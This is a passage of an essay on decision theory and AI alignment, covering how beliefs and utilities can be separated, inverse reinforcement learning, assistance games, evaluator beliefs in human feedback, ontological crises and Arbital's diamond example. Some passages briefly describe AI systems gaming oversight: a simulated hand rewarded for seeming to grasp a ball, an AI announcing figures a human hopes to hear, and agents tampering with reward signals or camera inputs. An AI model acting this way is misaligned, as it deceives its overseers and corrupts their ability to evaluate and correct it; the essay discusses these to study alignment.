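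Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane made a similar point in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with an example about currencies. In a simplified version, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and someone treats a bet that pays a dollar in the first case as just as good as one that pays a dollar in the second. If dollars have a constant value for this person, they must think the two exchange rates are equally likely. If yen have a constant value instead, a dollar is worth 1.5 times as much to them in the second case, so they must think the first has a probability of 0.6. The person's preferences are the same under both explanations, so we can't tell from them which currency has the constant value.

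Traders often use this freedom to price options as if every dollar were equally valuable, using "risk-neutral" probabilities that overstate the chance of losses. The prices are still right because the higher probabilities make up for ignoring the extra value of money in bad times. But anyone who used those probabilities to judge how likely a crash is would overestimate the chance.

### Learning utilities from behaviour

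Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied how a machine could work out an agent's goals from its behaviour in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They assumed that the agent acts optimally and, in the simplest case, that the observer knows how the environment responds to each action, which removes any doubt about beliefs. Many reward functions still fitted the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell chose among the candidates with rules of thumb, such as preferring rewards that make the observed actions much better than the alternatives. Such a rule picks out one function but gives little reason to think it is the agent's own.

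People don't always act optimally, and Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that this makes the ambiguity much worse. A human who stays home might be maximising the utilities in the flood table, or might have exactly the opposite utilities and be choosing the worst act every time. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the simplest explanation usually won't be the true one, because perfect rationality and perfect anti-rationality are both very simple to describe, while the real mixture of human goals and biases is complicated. An observer therefore has to assume something about how people's choices go wrong, and can't learn it from the choices alone.

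More recent work on assistance games avoids separating beliefs from utilities. In these games, a robot tries to maximise a human's utility function, which only the human knows. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses Savage's states, acts and outcomes but drops state-independence. Its robot learns one number for each whole act from the human's choices between acts. In the paper's example, an employee of an online shop can refund a customer at once, refuse, or ask to inspect the product first. The right choice depends partly on whether the customer is telling the truth.

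An employee who always refunds at once may think that nearly all customers are honest, or may not mind paying the occasional liar. The number that the robot learns for an immediate refund reflects both attitudes. This is enough if the robot only has to find acts that the employee would prefer, given the employee's own view of customers. But if the robot is better than the employee at spotting liars, it can't combine its better probabilities with a number that already includes the employee's. Benavoli and colleagues note that the learned function can be split into probabilities and utilities if the human's choices satisfy state-independence. They add that preferences determine the utilities of acts only up to an order-preserving transformation. The order is enough to find the human's favourite act, but not to find which act would be best with different probabilities.

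The human may not even have a single utility function for the AI to share. Suppose that evacuating tonight is worth 95 to them for safety alone and 75 for comfort alone, while staying is worth 90 on both counts. They will leave if they give safety more than 75% of the weight and stay if they give it less. If their weighting varies a little from night to night, they may choose differently on two otherwise identical nights. Benavoli and colleagues show that such a person's choices look irrational when a robot models them with a single utility function. They recommend letting people say that two options are incomparable, which the usual methods of collecting preference data for language models don't allow.

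### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Developers often train language models with human feedback. People rate the model's behaviour, and training makes highly rated behaviour more common. These ratings depend on what the evaluators believe the model did. In an early experiment with a simulated robot hand, evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour.

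Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating the rating as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. If the evaluator thought the hand had grasped the ball, the AI should learn that grasping is good. They describe each event by how much of each feature it has. They assume that an event's value is the sum of these amounts, each multiplied by how much the person likes that feature, and that the evaluator calculates the rating in the same way, but from the features they believe are present.

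Suppose the human values a dry house at 30 and the neighbour's farm being dry at 70, so keeping the house dry by flooding the farm is worth 30. The human sees the house on a camera but not the farm, and assumes that either both are dry or both are flooded. The AI opens the gate, which floods the farm and keeps the house dry. The human sees the dry house and rates the night 100. A learner that ignored the human's beliefs would conclude that a dry house and a flooded farm are together worth 100, while one that knew those beliefs would conclude only that a dry house and a dry farm are together worth 100, and couldn't tell from the rating how much each is worth.

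That conclusion is correct but incomplete, because it fits both a human who values the house at 30 and the farm at 70 and one who values them at 98 and 2, as the AI does. The ratings aren't enough to distinguish these two cases unless they include at least one night when the human believes that only the house or only the farm is dry. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can really occur can be produced by scaling and adding the combinations that the evaluator believes in across everything they see.

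The theorem assumes that the learner knows which features the human cares about, the degree to which each is present, and the degree to which the human believes it is present. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write all this down. They show that a more flexible model is enough if it can reproduce every set of values and ratings that the true model allows, and if the ratings leave no ambiguity within the flexible model. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave the experiments to later work.

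### Would talking help?

The human and the AI could also talk until they agree. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start from the same probabilities can't go on disagreeing about an event's probability once each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) analyzes how much communication the parties need to reach agreement when they start from different probabilities.

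His model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective is a function that gives every state a value between 0 and 1. The agents have different information about which state is actual. They take turns announcing the value they expect each objective to have, and revise their beliefs after each announcement. They agree when, for every objective, the expected values of any two agents are very likely to differ by no more than ε. Nayebi proves that there are cases in which any method of communicating needs at least

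Ω(M N² log(1/ε))

bits. The symbol Ω means that the number of bits grows at least in proportion to the expression in brackets. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the bound, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

For one human and one AI, this bound isn't large. If they want to agree to within 0.01, it is about 27 bits per objective, multiplied by an unspecified constant. It becomes unmanageable if there are as many objectives as states, because fifty yes-or-no facts already distinguish more than a million billion states. The bound is higher for some natural ways of communicating. If each bit can shift beliefs only by a limited factor, and the agents first work out a common starting point by a standard method, it also grows with the number of states multiplied by the distance between their initial probabilities. Nayebi concludes that people should try to align AI systems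 with a short list of widely shared objectives, because encoding all human values would take too much communication.

These lower bounds hold even for agents with unlimited computing power. For agents with limited power, Nayebi describes a method that reaches agreement with any chosen probability below 1, but his proof allows it an enormous number of steps. Two agents who share their initial probabilities and want only rough agreement on one objective could need far more steps than there are atoms in the universe. This is an upper limit for one method, and a better method might be much faster. The difficulty with rare events is better established. For methods that rely on sampling from each other's beliefs, Nayebi proves that a difference of size ν in the initial probabilities can take on the order of 1/ν samples to deal with. A disagreement of 1 in 10,000 about whether a dam will fail could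 thus take thousands of samples.

However, agents can agree in this sense without sharing a utility function. If the human has the real utilities in the flood table and the AI has the rescaled ones, both expect 90 from staying and 80 from evacuating, so their announcements match before the conversation begins. Nayebi rules out such cases by assuming that all the agents consider the same states and can work out the same value for each objective in every state. His theorem therefore measures how hard it is for agents to settle differences of belief when they already share a utility function. It also assumes that messages are honest, but an AI that wants the human to hand over the decision has a reason to announce whatever figures the human hopes to hear.

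### Narrowing the candidates

The human can learn more by asking about probabilities and utilities separately. If the human says a flood is 10% likely, the AI can take the products of probability and utility it learned for the flood from the human's choices and divide out the 0.1. The rescaled utilities then no longer fit.

The human's answer doesn't have to be exact. If the AI's reports are 0.3 and 0.05, it will make every choice correctly as long as the human states a figure between about 0.023 and 0.16. Accuracy matters more in the earlier variant, where the AI's reports are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The human's real probability of a flood in that variant is 0.2. If they say 0.25, the AI's threshold for evacuating also becomes 0.25, and the human loses about 0.3 of the 5 units they would have gained by deferring.

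Paying people for accurate answers can make the answers worse. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the payment is worth the same in every state. Suppose the human believes the probability of a flood is 0.1 and loses money according to the Brier score, but money will be worth twice as much to them after a flood. Their best report is then 0.18, which is high enough to make the AI stay home when its own probability is 0.3.

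One could also ask what the human would do if they were sure that a flood had a given chance of happening. They would leave at any chance above 0.2 if they had the real utilities, but only above 0.36 if they had the rescaled ones. Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed in 1983 to use such hypothetical preferences to separate probabilities from utilities. But the answers are only people's predictions about choices they have never faced.

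Real choices can help distinguish the human's real beliefs and utilities from the rescaled ones if they change the chance of a flood. Suppose someone offers the human a barrier that is certain to keep the river out but lowers the value of a dry night at home from 100 to 85. The human refuses if they have the real beliefs and utilities, because staying without the barrier is worth 90, but accepts if they have the rescaled ones, because a dry night with the barrier is then worth 85 × 1.125, or about 95.6.

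Even this test assumes that the human values outcomes less when the river actually floods. An observer could claim instead that the human values them less whenever the water is high enough to flood the house without a barrier. The barrier doesn't change how high the water is, so outcomes on those nights would still have half their usual value. Buying the barrier would then be worth 0.2 × 42.5 + 0.8 × 95.6 = 85, and the human would refuse it with either set of beliefs and utilities.

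It is often reasonable to rule out rather odd utility functions, such as that of someone who cares less about everything because a barrier is holding back water. The assumptions can also be fairly weak. In the original flood decision, the AI will choose correctly as long as its estimate of how much dry nights matter relative to floods is at most 1.7 times too high or 4.7 times too low. Assumptions like these, together with a rough statement of the human's beliefs, are enough for a decision as simple as whether to evacuate. They are less reliable for rare events, because people find it hard to say whether a probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, and an AI that uses the wrong figure will get the event's relative importance wrong by a factor of ten.

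The human has to learn the AI's utilities as well as make their own known, and the AI's choices also reveal only products of probability and utility. In some ways the AI is easier to question. A tester can give it thousands of imaginary flood nights, state the probability of a flood each time, and find the probability at which it switches from staying to evacuating. If it switches at 0.2, it weighs a missed flood against a needless evacuation as the human does. Once the tester knows this, the earlier test of varying the stakes can show which probabilities guide the AI's choices on real nights. These results are reliable only if the AI accepts the stated probabilities and would choose the same way if the river were real.

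## To which outcomes are the utilities attached?

In the flood decision, the human gives evacuating a utility of 80, but evacuating can have more than one outcome. Suppose the council sometimes closes a street after an evacuation and never lets the residents return. The human thinks that, whether or not the river floods, evacuees have a 90% chance of returning home, which the human values at 86, and a 10% chance of permanent displacement, valued at 26. The utility of 80 is the average of these values, weighted by the human's probabilities: 0.9 × 86 + 0.1 × 26 = 80.

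The coarse outcome "evacuated" groups together finer outcomes that the human values differently. Its utility is therefore already an expected utility, which depends on the human's beliefs about the council as well as on how much they would mind losing their home.

Suppose the AI has studied past evacuations and puts the chance of displacement at 50%. If it values the two finer outcomes as the human does, evacuating is worth 0.5 × 86 + 0.5 × 26 = 56. Its flood probability tonight is 0.3, so staying is worth 70.

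| What the AI copies from the human | Stay | Evacuate | AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The utility of "evacuated" (80) | 70 | 80 | Evacuate |
| The utilities of "returned home" (86) and "displaced" (26) | 70 | 56 | Stay |

Both versions of the AI share the human's utility function in some sense. The version that copies the coarse utility combines its own probability of a flood with the human's probability of displacement. The version that copies the fine utilities uses its own probabilities throughout, but it assigns evacuating a different value from the one the human would state if asked.

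If the AI is right about displacement, the fine copy makes better choices than the coarse copy. With reported flood probabilities of 0.3 and 0.05, as in the original example, the coarse copy's choices are worth 87.2 on average, while always staying home, as the fine copy does, is worth 90. But a tester who gave both copies thousands of imaginary flood nights would probably prefer the coarse one, because it switches from staying to evacuating at a flood probability of 0.2, as the human does. The fine copy switches at 0.44, so it seems to give floods too little weight.

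### Jeffrey's formula

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a decision theory around averages of this kind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, Savage separated the states that people have beliefs about from the outcomes that they want. Jeffrey gave both a probability and a desirability to propositions, such as "it rains" or "I evacuate". An act is simply a proposition that the person can make true. The desirability of a proposition A is

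Des(A) = Σ_w P(w | A) × U(w),

where each w is a world, meaning a complete description of how things might be, P(w | A) is the probability of that world given A, and U(w) is its utility. In the example, the worlds in which the human evacuates fall into two groups, and the formula gives 80 with the human's probabilities and 56 with the AI's.

We can also apply the formula without mentioning worlds. If A₁, A₂ and so on are parts of A that exclude each other and together cover every way A could be true, then

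Des(A) = Σᵢ P(Aᵢ | A) × Des(Aᵢ).

The parts can be as coarse or as fine as we like. We could divide rain, for instance, by whether one goes to the beach or by how many millimetres fall in an hour. Every division gives the same desirability, as long as we use one person's probabilities throughout.

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, point out that this property lets people treat a guaranteed million dollars as a single outcome. Even a guaranteed million is a gamble, because the person who receives it may still fall ill or lose it in a lawsuit. But expected utility theory gives the right answer if the utility of "a million dollars" is the average over all the ways life might then go.

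Some other decision theories lack this property. Thoma and Weisberg examine a theory by Lara Buchak in which cautious people give less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. In one version of the theory, a gamble with three equally likely outcomes, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2, is worth 5/9. If we first combine the two worst outcomes into one and give it the value the theory assigns to the pair, the gamble is worth only 4/9. A person who follows this theory therefore has to start from the most finely divided outcomes.

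Grouping outcomes is harmless when one person who maximises expected utility does both the grouping and the choosing, but it can do harm when the human groups and the AI chooses. For an outcome with two parts, the error is the difference between the human's and the AI's probabilities for one part, multiplied by the difference between the values of the two parts. In the example this is 0.4 × 60 = 24, the gap between 80 and 56. There would be no error if the human and the AI agreed about the chance of displacement, or if the human didn't mind moving.

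### Which utilities should the AI copy?

A human who trusts the AI about displacement as well as floods should want it to copy the fine utilities. Suppose the human thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the AI will put displacement at 50% and a 0.8 chance that it will rule displacement out, whatever its flood forecast, and would adopt either figure. The average is 10%, the human's present probability. When its flood forecast is 0.3, the fine copy will evacuate only if it has ruled out displacement. Letting the fine copy decide has an expected utility of 92.56, compared with 92 for the coarse copy. The gain is another instance of Good's theorem, because the fine copy uses the displacement forecast as well as the flood forecast.

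But a good record of forecasting rivers is little evidence that an AI understands councils. If the human trusts only its flood forecasts and keeps their own 10% for displacement, they should want the coarse copy, because the utility it gives to "evacuated" already includes that 10%. By the human's probabilities, the coarse copy is still worth 92, while a fine copy that puts displacement at 50% would keep the human home every night and be worth 90.

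People rarely decide deliberately which outcomes to attach their utilities to. A human who assigns evacuating a utility of 80 may never have separated the chance of displacement from how bad displacement would be.

### Savage's small worlds

One solution would be to attach utilities only to outcomes that include everything the human cares about. Savage illustrated this with a person who is going on a picnic and can afford either a tennis racket or a bathing suit. If the outcomes were owning a racket and owning a bathing suit, the person's preference between them would depend on whether the picnic was near water. Savage therefore treated the two purchases as acts, and the outcomes as experiences such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on the beach with a new racket while everyone else swims.

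A refreshing swim is a coarse outcome too, since the swimmer may catch a cold. Savage accepted that people must confine their attention to a "small world" that leaves out most of what could happen. In his analysis, the outcomes of a small world are acts in the "grand world", which leaves nothing out, and their utilities are expected utilities. He could not formulate criteria for choosing a small world and thought it might be a matter of judgement and experience.

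Adding detail doesn't always improve the choice. Suppose the human's utility of 0 for being at home in a flood also averages over two outcomes, rescue (99% likely, worth 10) and drowning (1% likely, worth −990). The AI puts the chance of drowning at 6%, which makes being at home in a flood worth −50 and staying tonight worth 55. Evacuating is worth 56, so an AI that copied all four fine utilities would evacuate. The AI that copied only the coarse utilities would also evacuate, but by luck. The AI that separated displacement from returning home but left the flood as a single outcome would stay, which is worse by its own probabilities.

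Describing outcomes in the finest detail causes trouble for Savage's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who likes lemonade better on hot days, so that the outcome has to be "lemonade in hot weather". Savage's theorem requires preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including an act that results in "lemonade in hot weather" in a state where the weather is cold. Finer outcomes create more of these impossible acts. Jeffrey's theory requires preferences only between propositions that the person considers possible, which Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein count as an advantage in *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025).

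A small world can also leave out details that make an outcome worth more in one state than in another. An observer can then infer the wrong probabilities from the person's choices. Savage called such a small world a "pseudo-microcosm" if the choices still satisfy all his postulates. He thought people were unlikely to be misled by one, but he couldn't find a practical test to rule one out, and he called this "ground for caution".

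In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) stresses that Savage thought it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. On Binmore's reading, Savage thought this because people's first judgements are often inconsistent. In a small world, people can consider in advance everything that might happen and revise their judgements until they are consistent, but in a large world they will think about some possibilities only when these arise, and may then reasonably change their minds. A human who has never thought about permanent displacement may not have a settled value of 26 for an AI to copy.

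Other decision theories face this difficulty too. In *The small world's problem is everyone's problem*, Greco (2023) argues that critics of probabilistic decision theory apply a double standard when they test it on grand-world problems but praise a rival for its handling of small-world ones.

The philosopher Edward McClennen held that an outcome is final wherever the agent chooses to stop looking ahead. If the human had really stopped at "evacuated", that outcome would be worth 80 whatever the AI knew about the council. But most people would value evacuation differently if they heard that half of all evacuees never return. Thoma and Weisberg also object that details a person ignores in one choice will matter to them in others.

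A more useful question is whether a small world is detailed enough for a particular decision. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) look for conditions under which the limited picture of a person whose awareness grows over time is adequate in this sense. For a human deferring to an AI, a coarse outcome is adequate if replacing it with finer ones wouldn't change the AI's choice. For example, if tonight's flood probability were 0.05, staying would be worth 92.5 even with the AI's figure for drowning. Evacuating would be worth at most 86, so neither the human nor the AI would need to consider displacement.

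### Utilities without complete worlds

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020) that a rational agent doesn't need utilities for complete worlds. He opposes a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that an agent's beliefs are about complete physical configurations of the universe, that its utility function gives each configuration a number, and that a computer could calculate that number to any desired accuracy. On this view, a human who cares about returning home needs a utility function that can detect homes in a description of particles.

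Demski starts from the things an agent can think about. He uses axioms associated with Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, which give probabilities and desirabilities to events. Events can be joined with "and", "or" and "not", but they don't have to be sets of worlds. The axioms assume that any event can be divided further, so there are no complete worlds, meaning events that settle every question. "I return home" has the same standing as a statement about quarks. The desirability of an event must still equal the average desirability of its parts, but nobody has to calculate it from them. The human can therefore value evacuating at 80 without having a value for any complete world. Demski finds it hard to believe that people have utility functions even approximately, and much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

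His argument against the third part of reductive utility concerns a button. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. If nobody ever presses it, a program that examined the endless history day by day could never establish this, so it couldn't calculate the history's utility. An agent can still have an expected utility and revise it each day. Suppose it assigns probability 0.1 to never pressing the button and 0.9/2ⁿ to pressing it on day n. Its expected utility starts at 8. After three days without a press, the probability that it will never press the button has risen to 0.47, and its expected utility has fallen to about 0.6.

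In a review of the essay, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, agreed that an agent shouldn't have to redefine its values whenever physics advances, but found the case for the Jeffrey–Bolker approach weak. She argued that a full solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski hoped that logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, could meet these requirements, but Kosoy thought he had not shown that it could. She also considered the approach unnecessary because her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem while keeping a utility function, though she acknowledged that her theory has drawbacks.

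Kosoy doubted that anyone needs utility functions that a computer can't calculate, and she gave a variant of the button example in which Demski's method also fails. In her variant, someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any sequence of events over the first n days. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute, so the agent can't calculate its expected utility.

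In discussion with Demski, Kosoy suggested attaching utilities to a large-scale description of the world and using detailed physics only to predict what happens at that scale. A flood AI built this way would value returning home and displacement as the human does, and would use river physics and the council's records to estimate how likely each is. Demski replied that people are unclear about which large-scale things they value, and may never finish working it out. The flood example supports both of them, since Kosoy's method gives sensible choices once someone has listed the right outcomes, but the human who gave a value for "evacuated" had left out an outcome.

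### Agreeing about events

The Jeffrey–Bolker approach means that the human and the AI don't have to value complete worlds before they can share values. However, it makes the argument's second premise harder to state. The human's desirabilities include 80 for evacuating, 86 for evacuating and returning, and 26 for evacuating and being displaced. If the AI shared all three, its probability of returning after an evacuation would have to be

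(80 − 26) / (86 − 26) = 0.9,

which is the human's own probability. The same calculation works for any event with two parts that the human values differently. An AI that shared all the human's desirabilities would therefore have the human's probabilities for every such division, and couldn't have better ones. The first two premises can both be true only if "the same utility function" means agreement about a limited list of events.

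A theory with complete worlds supplies a natural list of outcomes. The human and the AI can agree about the utility of every world and disagree about how likely each one is. Without worlds, every list consists of events that someone could divide further, and the two may disagree about the chances of the new parts, as they did about drowning. Doing without worlds therefore moves the difficulty to the choice of events, and it may not even describe different preferences. The standard example of an ordering that fits this approach, which Bolker (1998) gave in a talk called *The Logic of Decision*, ranks sets by the expected value of a function, so it still relies on a utility function.

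The approach also makes a person's probabilities harder to recover from their preferences. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function, but Bolker's generally doesn't. Leaving drowning aside, the human would have the same preferences between all the events in the example if they put the probability of displacement at 4.6% and of a flood at 1.8%, and valued displacement at −61, returning home at 87 and a flood at home at −400. If the AI combined these utilities with its own probabilities, evacuating would be worth 13 and staying −50, so it would evacuate. With the human's actual fine utilities, it would stay. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to restore uniqueness. James Joyce adds conditions on which propositions the person considers more likely, and Richard Bradley adds preferences about "if" statements.

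For a single decision, the human and the AI can build the list of outcomes as they go. The AI reports what it expects to follow from each act, and the human splits any outcome that combines cases of different value to the human, if the probabilities of those cases are a surprise. For example, on learning that half of all evacuees never return, the human would replace the single utility for "evacuated" with 86 for those who return and 26 for those who are displaced. This works only if the AI can describe displacement and uses "displaced" in the same sense as the human.

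## What happens to a utility function when the AI describes the world in other terms?

The flood AI might forecast the river from upstream discharge rates, air pressure and soil saturation, and have no variable for "displaced" or even "my house is dry". The human thinks about whether it has rained, whether the river looks high and whether the house will flood. The human's utility function assigns values to outcomes described in the human's terms, so the AI can use it only if something connects those terms to its own.

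Connecting the AI's states to the human's is simple if the AI only divides the human's states more finely. In Savage's egg example, each of the 4,096 states of the larger world falls within exactly one of the two states of the smaller world. If the human doesn't care about the finer differences, the AI can give each of its states the utility of the human state that contains it. The connection is harder to make if one of the AI's states covers both cases the human would call dry and cases the human would call flooded. It is harder still if something the human values has no counterpart in the AI's description.

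These difficulties are more likely with an AI that forecasts well. An AI that used only the human's variables couldn't distinguish two nights when the river looked equally high but the soil was wetter on one of them. It could add soil saturation and keep the human's other variables, but Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why training may not produce such a model. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. If the network only has to predict, nothing in this process preserves a familiar concept that doesn't help with prediction. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes long-term forecasts about society from principles about how ideas spread, without referring to what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about models whose concepts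 are simply different from human ones, rather than more detailed or more general.

The argument's premise that the AI has better probabilities therefore makes its other premise, that the human and the AI use the same states and outcomes, less likely to be true. Both can still be true, because an AI can forecast better just by having more data about the variables the human already uses.

### Translating the utility function

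An agent faces an ontological crisis when it adopts a new ontology to which its utility function doesn't apply (de Blanc, 2011, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*). De Blanc's example is an AI that aims to keep part of space at a certain temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the AI switches to quantum physics, its new description of the world may not include atoms, in which case it can't tell which states meet its goal.

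An agent can avoid the crisis if its goal concerns only the signals it receives, because the possible signals stay the same whatever it believes about the world. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, for example, maximises a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people who build an AI care about what it does to the world, and an agent with such a goal may tamper with the signal.

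He proposes instead to translate the utility function. In his model, an ontology is a finite list of states that the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent acts, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The agent then receives an observation whose probability depends on the new state. The agent has the same possible actions and observations in the old and new ontologies.

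The translation needs a map φ, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old states. If U is the old utility function, the utility of a new state s is

U₁(s) = Σᵣ φ(r | s) × U(r),

where the sum covers every old state r. If s corresponds entirely to one old state, it simply takes over that state's utility.

To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map, from the old states to the new ones. With a good pair of maps, one should be able to translate a new state into the old ontology, predict an action's effect there, translate the result back, and get nearly the same prediction as the new ontology gives directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and translating a state should change the expected observations as little as possible. De Blanc measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution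 approximates another. A program then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

He tested the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places in a row. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Standing at the right end has a utility of 1, and standing anywhere else has a utility of 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. The best map from ten runs of the search was as follows:

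| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old corridor | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect. The middle place causes no trouble because it corresponds to two old places that both had a utility of 0. But if the agent's goal had been to stand in the old second place, the new second place would have a utility of 1 and the middle place a utility of 0.503. That figure is partly arbitrary. Because the corridor is symmetric, a mirror image of the map, in which the middle place corresponds slightly more to the other old place, would have scored equally well.

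De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original information. This is true of the ends of the corridor, but the middle place comes back as itself only 28% of the time, less often than as either of its neighbours. The search also found several local optima (maps that no small change improves), so a different starting point can produce a different translation.

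### A half-flooded house

The same thing could happen by the river. Suppose the AI distinguishes between no water in the house, groundwater seeping into the cellar, and the river coming over the doorstep, while the human thinks of the house only as dry or flooded. Tonight the AI gives its three states probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Evacuating is still worth 80, and the value of staying depends on how the map treats seepage.

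| Seepage corresponds to | Utility of seepage | Expected utility of staying |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded | 0 | 70 |
| Flooded or dry, equally | 50 | 80 |
| Dry | 100 | 90 |

With an equal split, staying and evacuating tie. If the split were slightly uneven, like the one in the corridor, a difference in the third decimal place would determine whether the human left home.

An equal split also treats seepage as a coin toss between a dry house and a flooded one, when it is a definite condition that the human has never valued. A human with books in the cellar might value it at 20, and one with an empty cellar might value it at 90. De Blanc's method doesn't distinguish between them, because it compares only how states behave and what the agent would observe in them.

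The translation doesn't have to be exact for the AI to be useful. An error in it has the same effect as a difference in utilities, so the earlier limit on the loss still applies. On a night when seepage has a probability of 0.01, an error of 50 in its utility would change the expected value of staying by only 0.5.

The method can also reverse what the human values when two maps tie. Suppose the human wants a stranger abroad to be happy. In the human's model, the stranger is either permanently happy or permanently unhappy, and nothing the human can do or observe depends on which. A map that swaps the two states scores exactly as well as one that keeps them in place, so the AI could end up valuing the stranger's unhappiness. The reversal makes no difference until the AI gains an action that affects the stranger. De Blanc leaves open what to do when an agent's sensors or actions change. He describes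 his method as ad hoc and says the computation would be impractical for large ontologies.

### Finding the diamonds

Arbital, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky set up to explain topics such as AI safety, has a page called *Ontology identification problem*. The page discusses how to write a program with unlimited computing power that would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. This goal seems much easier to define than human values. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

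Even this goal can fail in two ways. The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, a problem Arbital calls an unknown substrate. They can define carbon by its six protons and protons by their quarks, but something unknown may underlie quarks. Or they may know what diamonds are but be unable to find them in the AI's model of the world, which is an unknown representation. In the flood example, a human with this second problem would know what a wet kitchen is, but not which of the AI's millions of numbers depend on the water in it.

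Arbital illustrates the problem of an unknown substrate with programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an AI to make diamonds, which it measures by counting the carbon atoms that have the right bonds. The AI considers only universes in which atoms are the smallest things. When it sees the results of nuclear physics experiments, it can't consider a universe containing nuclei, so its simplest explanation is that it lives in a universe of indivisible atoms, where an enormous computer is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what its camera shows. It will then try to make diamonds outside the simulation, and it is hard to predict what it would do.

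The AI behaves exactly as if it believed in nuclear physics but didn't care about diamonds that contain nuclei. A universe with zero probability can't affect its choices, and neither can a universe in which every outcome has the same utility. An observer therefore couldn't tell from its choices whether its beliefs or its values were at fault.

An AI may have an excellent model of the world in a representation its programmers don't understand, so that they know the meaning only of its inputs and outputs. They could reward it for pictures of diamonds, but then it could show pictures to its own camera instead of making diamonds. According to Arbital, this problem should arise long before an AI discovers new physics, because an AI may find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows about. A practical AI would use several levels of description, such as wing shapes for aerodynamics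 and atoms for chemistry, and its utility function would have to keep working as these levels changed.

Arbital suggests that programmers could restrict the AI to models they can read, such as networks of causes and effects, and look there for a category that matches diamonds. They could also define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. A third approach is for the AI to ask its programmers when it is unsure, but it would first have to find them in its new model. If its old definition described the programmers as made of atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem finding them as it has finding diamonds.

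A reader commenting on the page objects that the difficulty comes from the choice of example, since nobody would define human values as a list of atoms. The reader argues that if an AI can learn from experience what "programmer" means, it can learn the same way what the word means under a new physical theory. This is a good answer to the problem of an unknown substrate, since people still recognised diamonds after they discovered nuclei. It is less convincing for an unknown representation, because the AI might learn only to predict when people would call something a diamond.

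### Rescuing an old value

An AI that can find what an old concept referred to still has to decide whether that thing has the same value. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. It recommends that they value this motion, because it is what warmth was all along, rather than conclude that warmth doesn't exist and that they have nothing left to value. By default, if X turns out to consist of Y, then Y should replace X in the utility function.

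This rule works well for a dry house, but it is harder to apply when the old concept covered more than one thing. People who valued "heat" might have counted both the heat of a fire and the heat of chili peppers. When they learn that these have different physical explanations, they might go on valuing both, or they might decide that they only ever cared about the heat of fires.

A value can also depend on a false theory. Suppose someone believed that heat was an invisible fluid called caloric and decided that caloric made warmth good. The closest thing to caloric in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be odd for this person to start valuing electricity. Arbital suggests going back to the feeling the person had about warmth before the theory, and connecting that feeling to the motion of particles.

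It is less clear how far to go back when a belief didn't come from a factual mistake. Someone who believes in private property may be troubled to learn that their body constantly exchanges atoms with the air, which nobody owns. They could adapt the whole theory of property to a world of atoms, or start again from their feelings about ownership and reward. Arbital describes both options as reasonable and doesn't choose between them.

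Arbital also accepts that a person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent as one who cared about moving particles. Better physics can't show that either person is making a mistake. An AI with perfect probabilities would know exactly how the particles will move, but it couldn't work out from that which of these two people the human should become.

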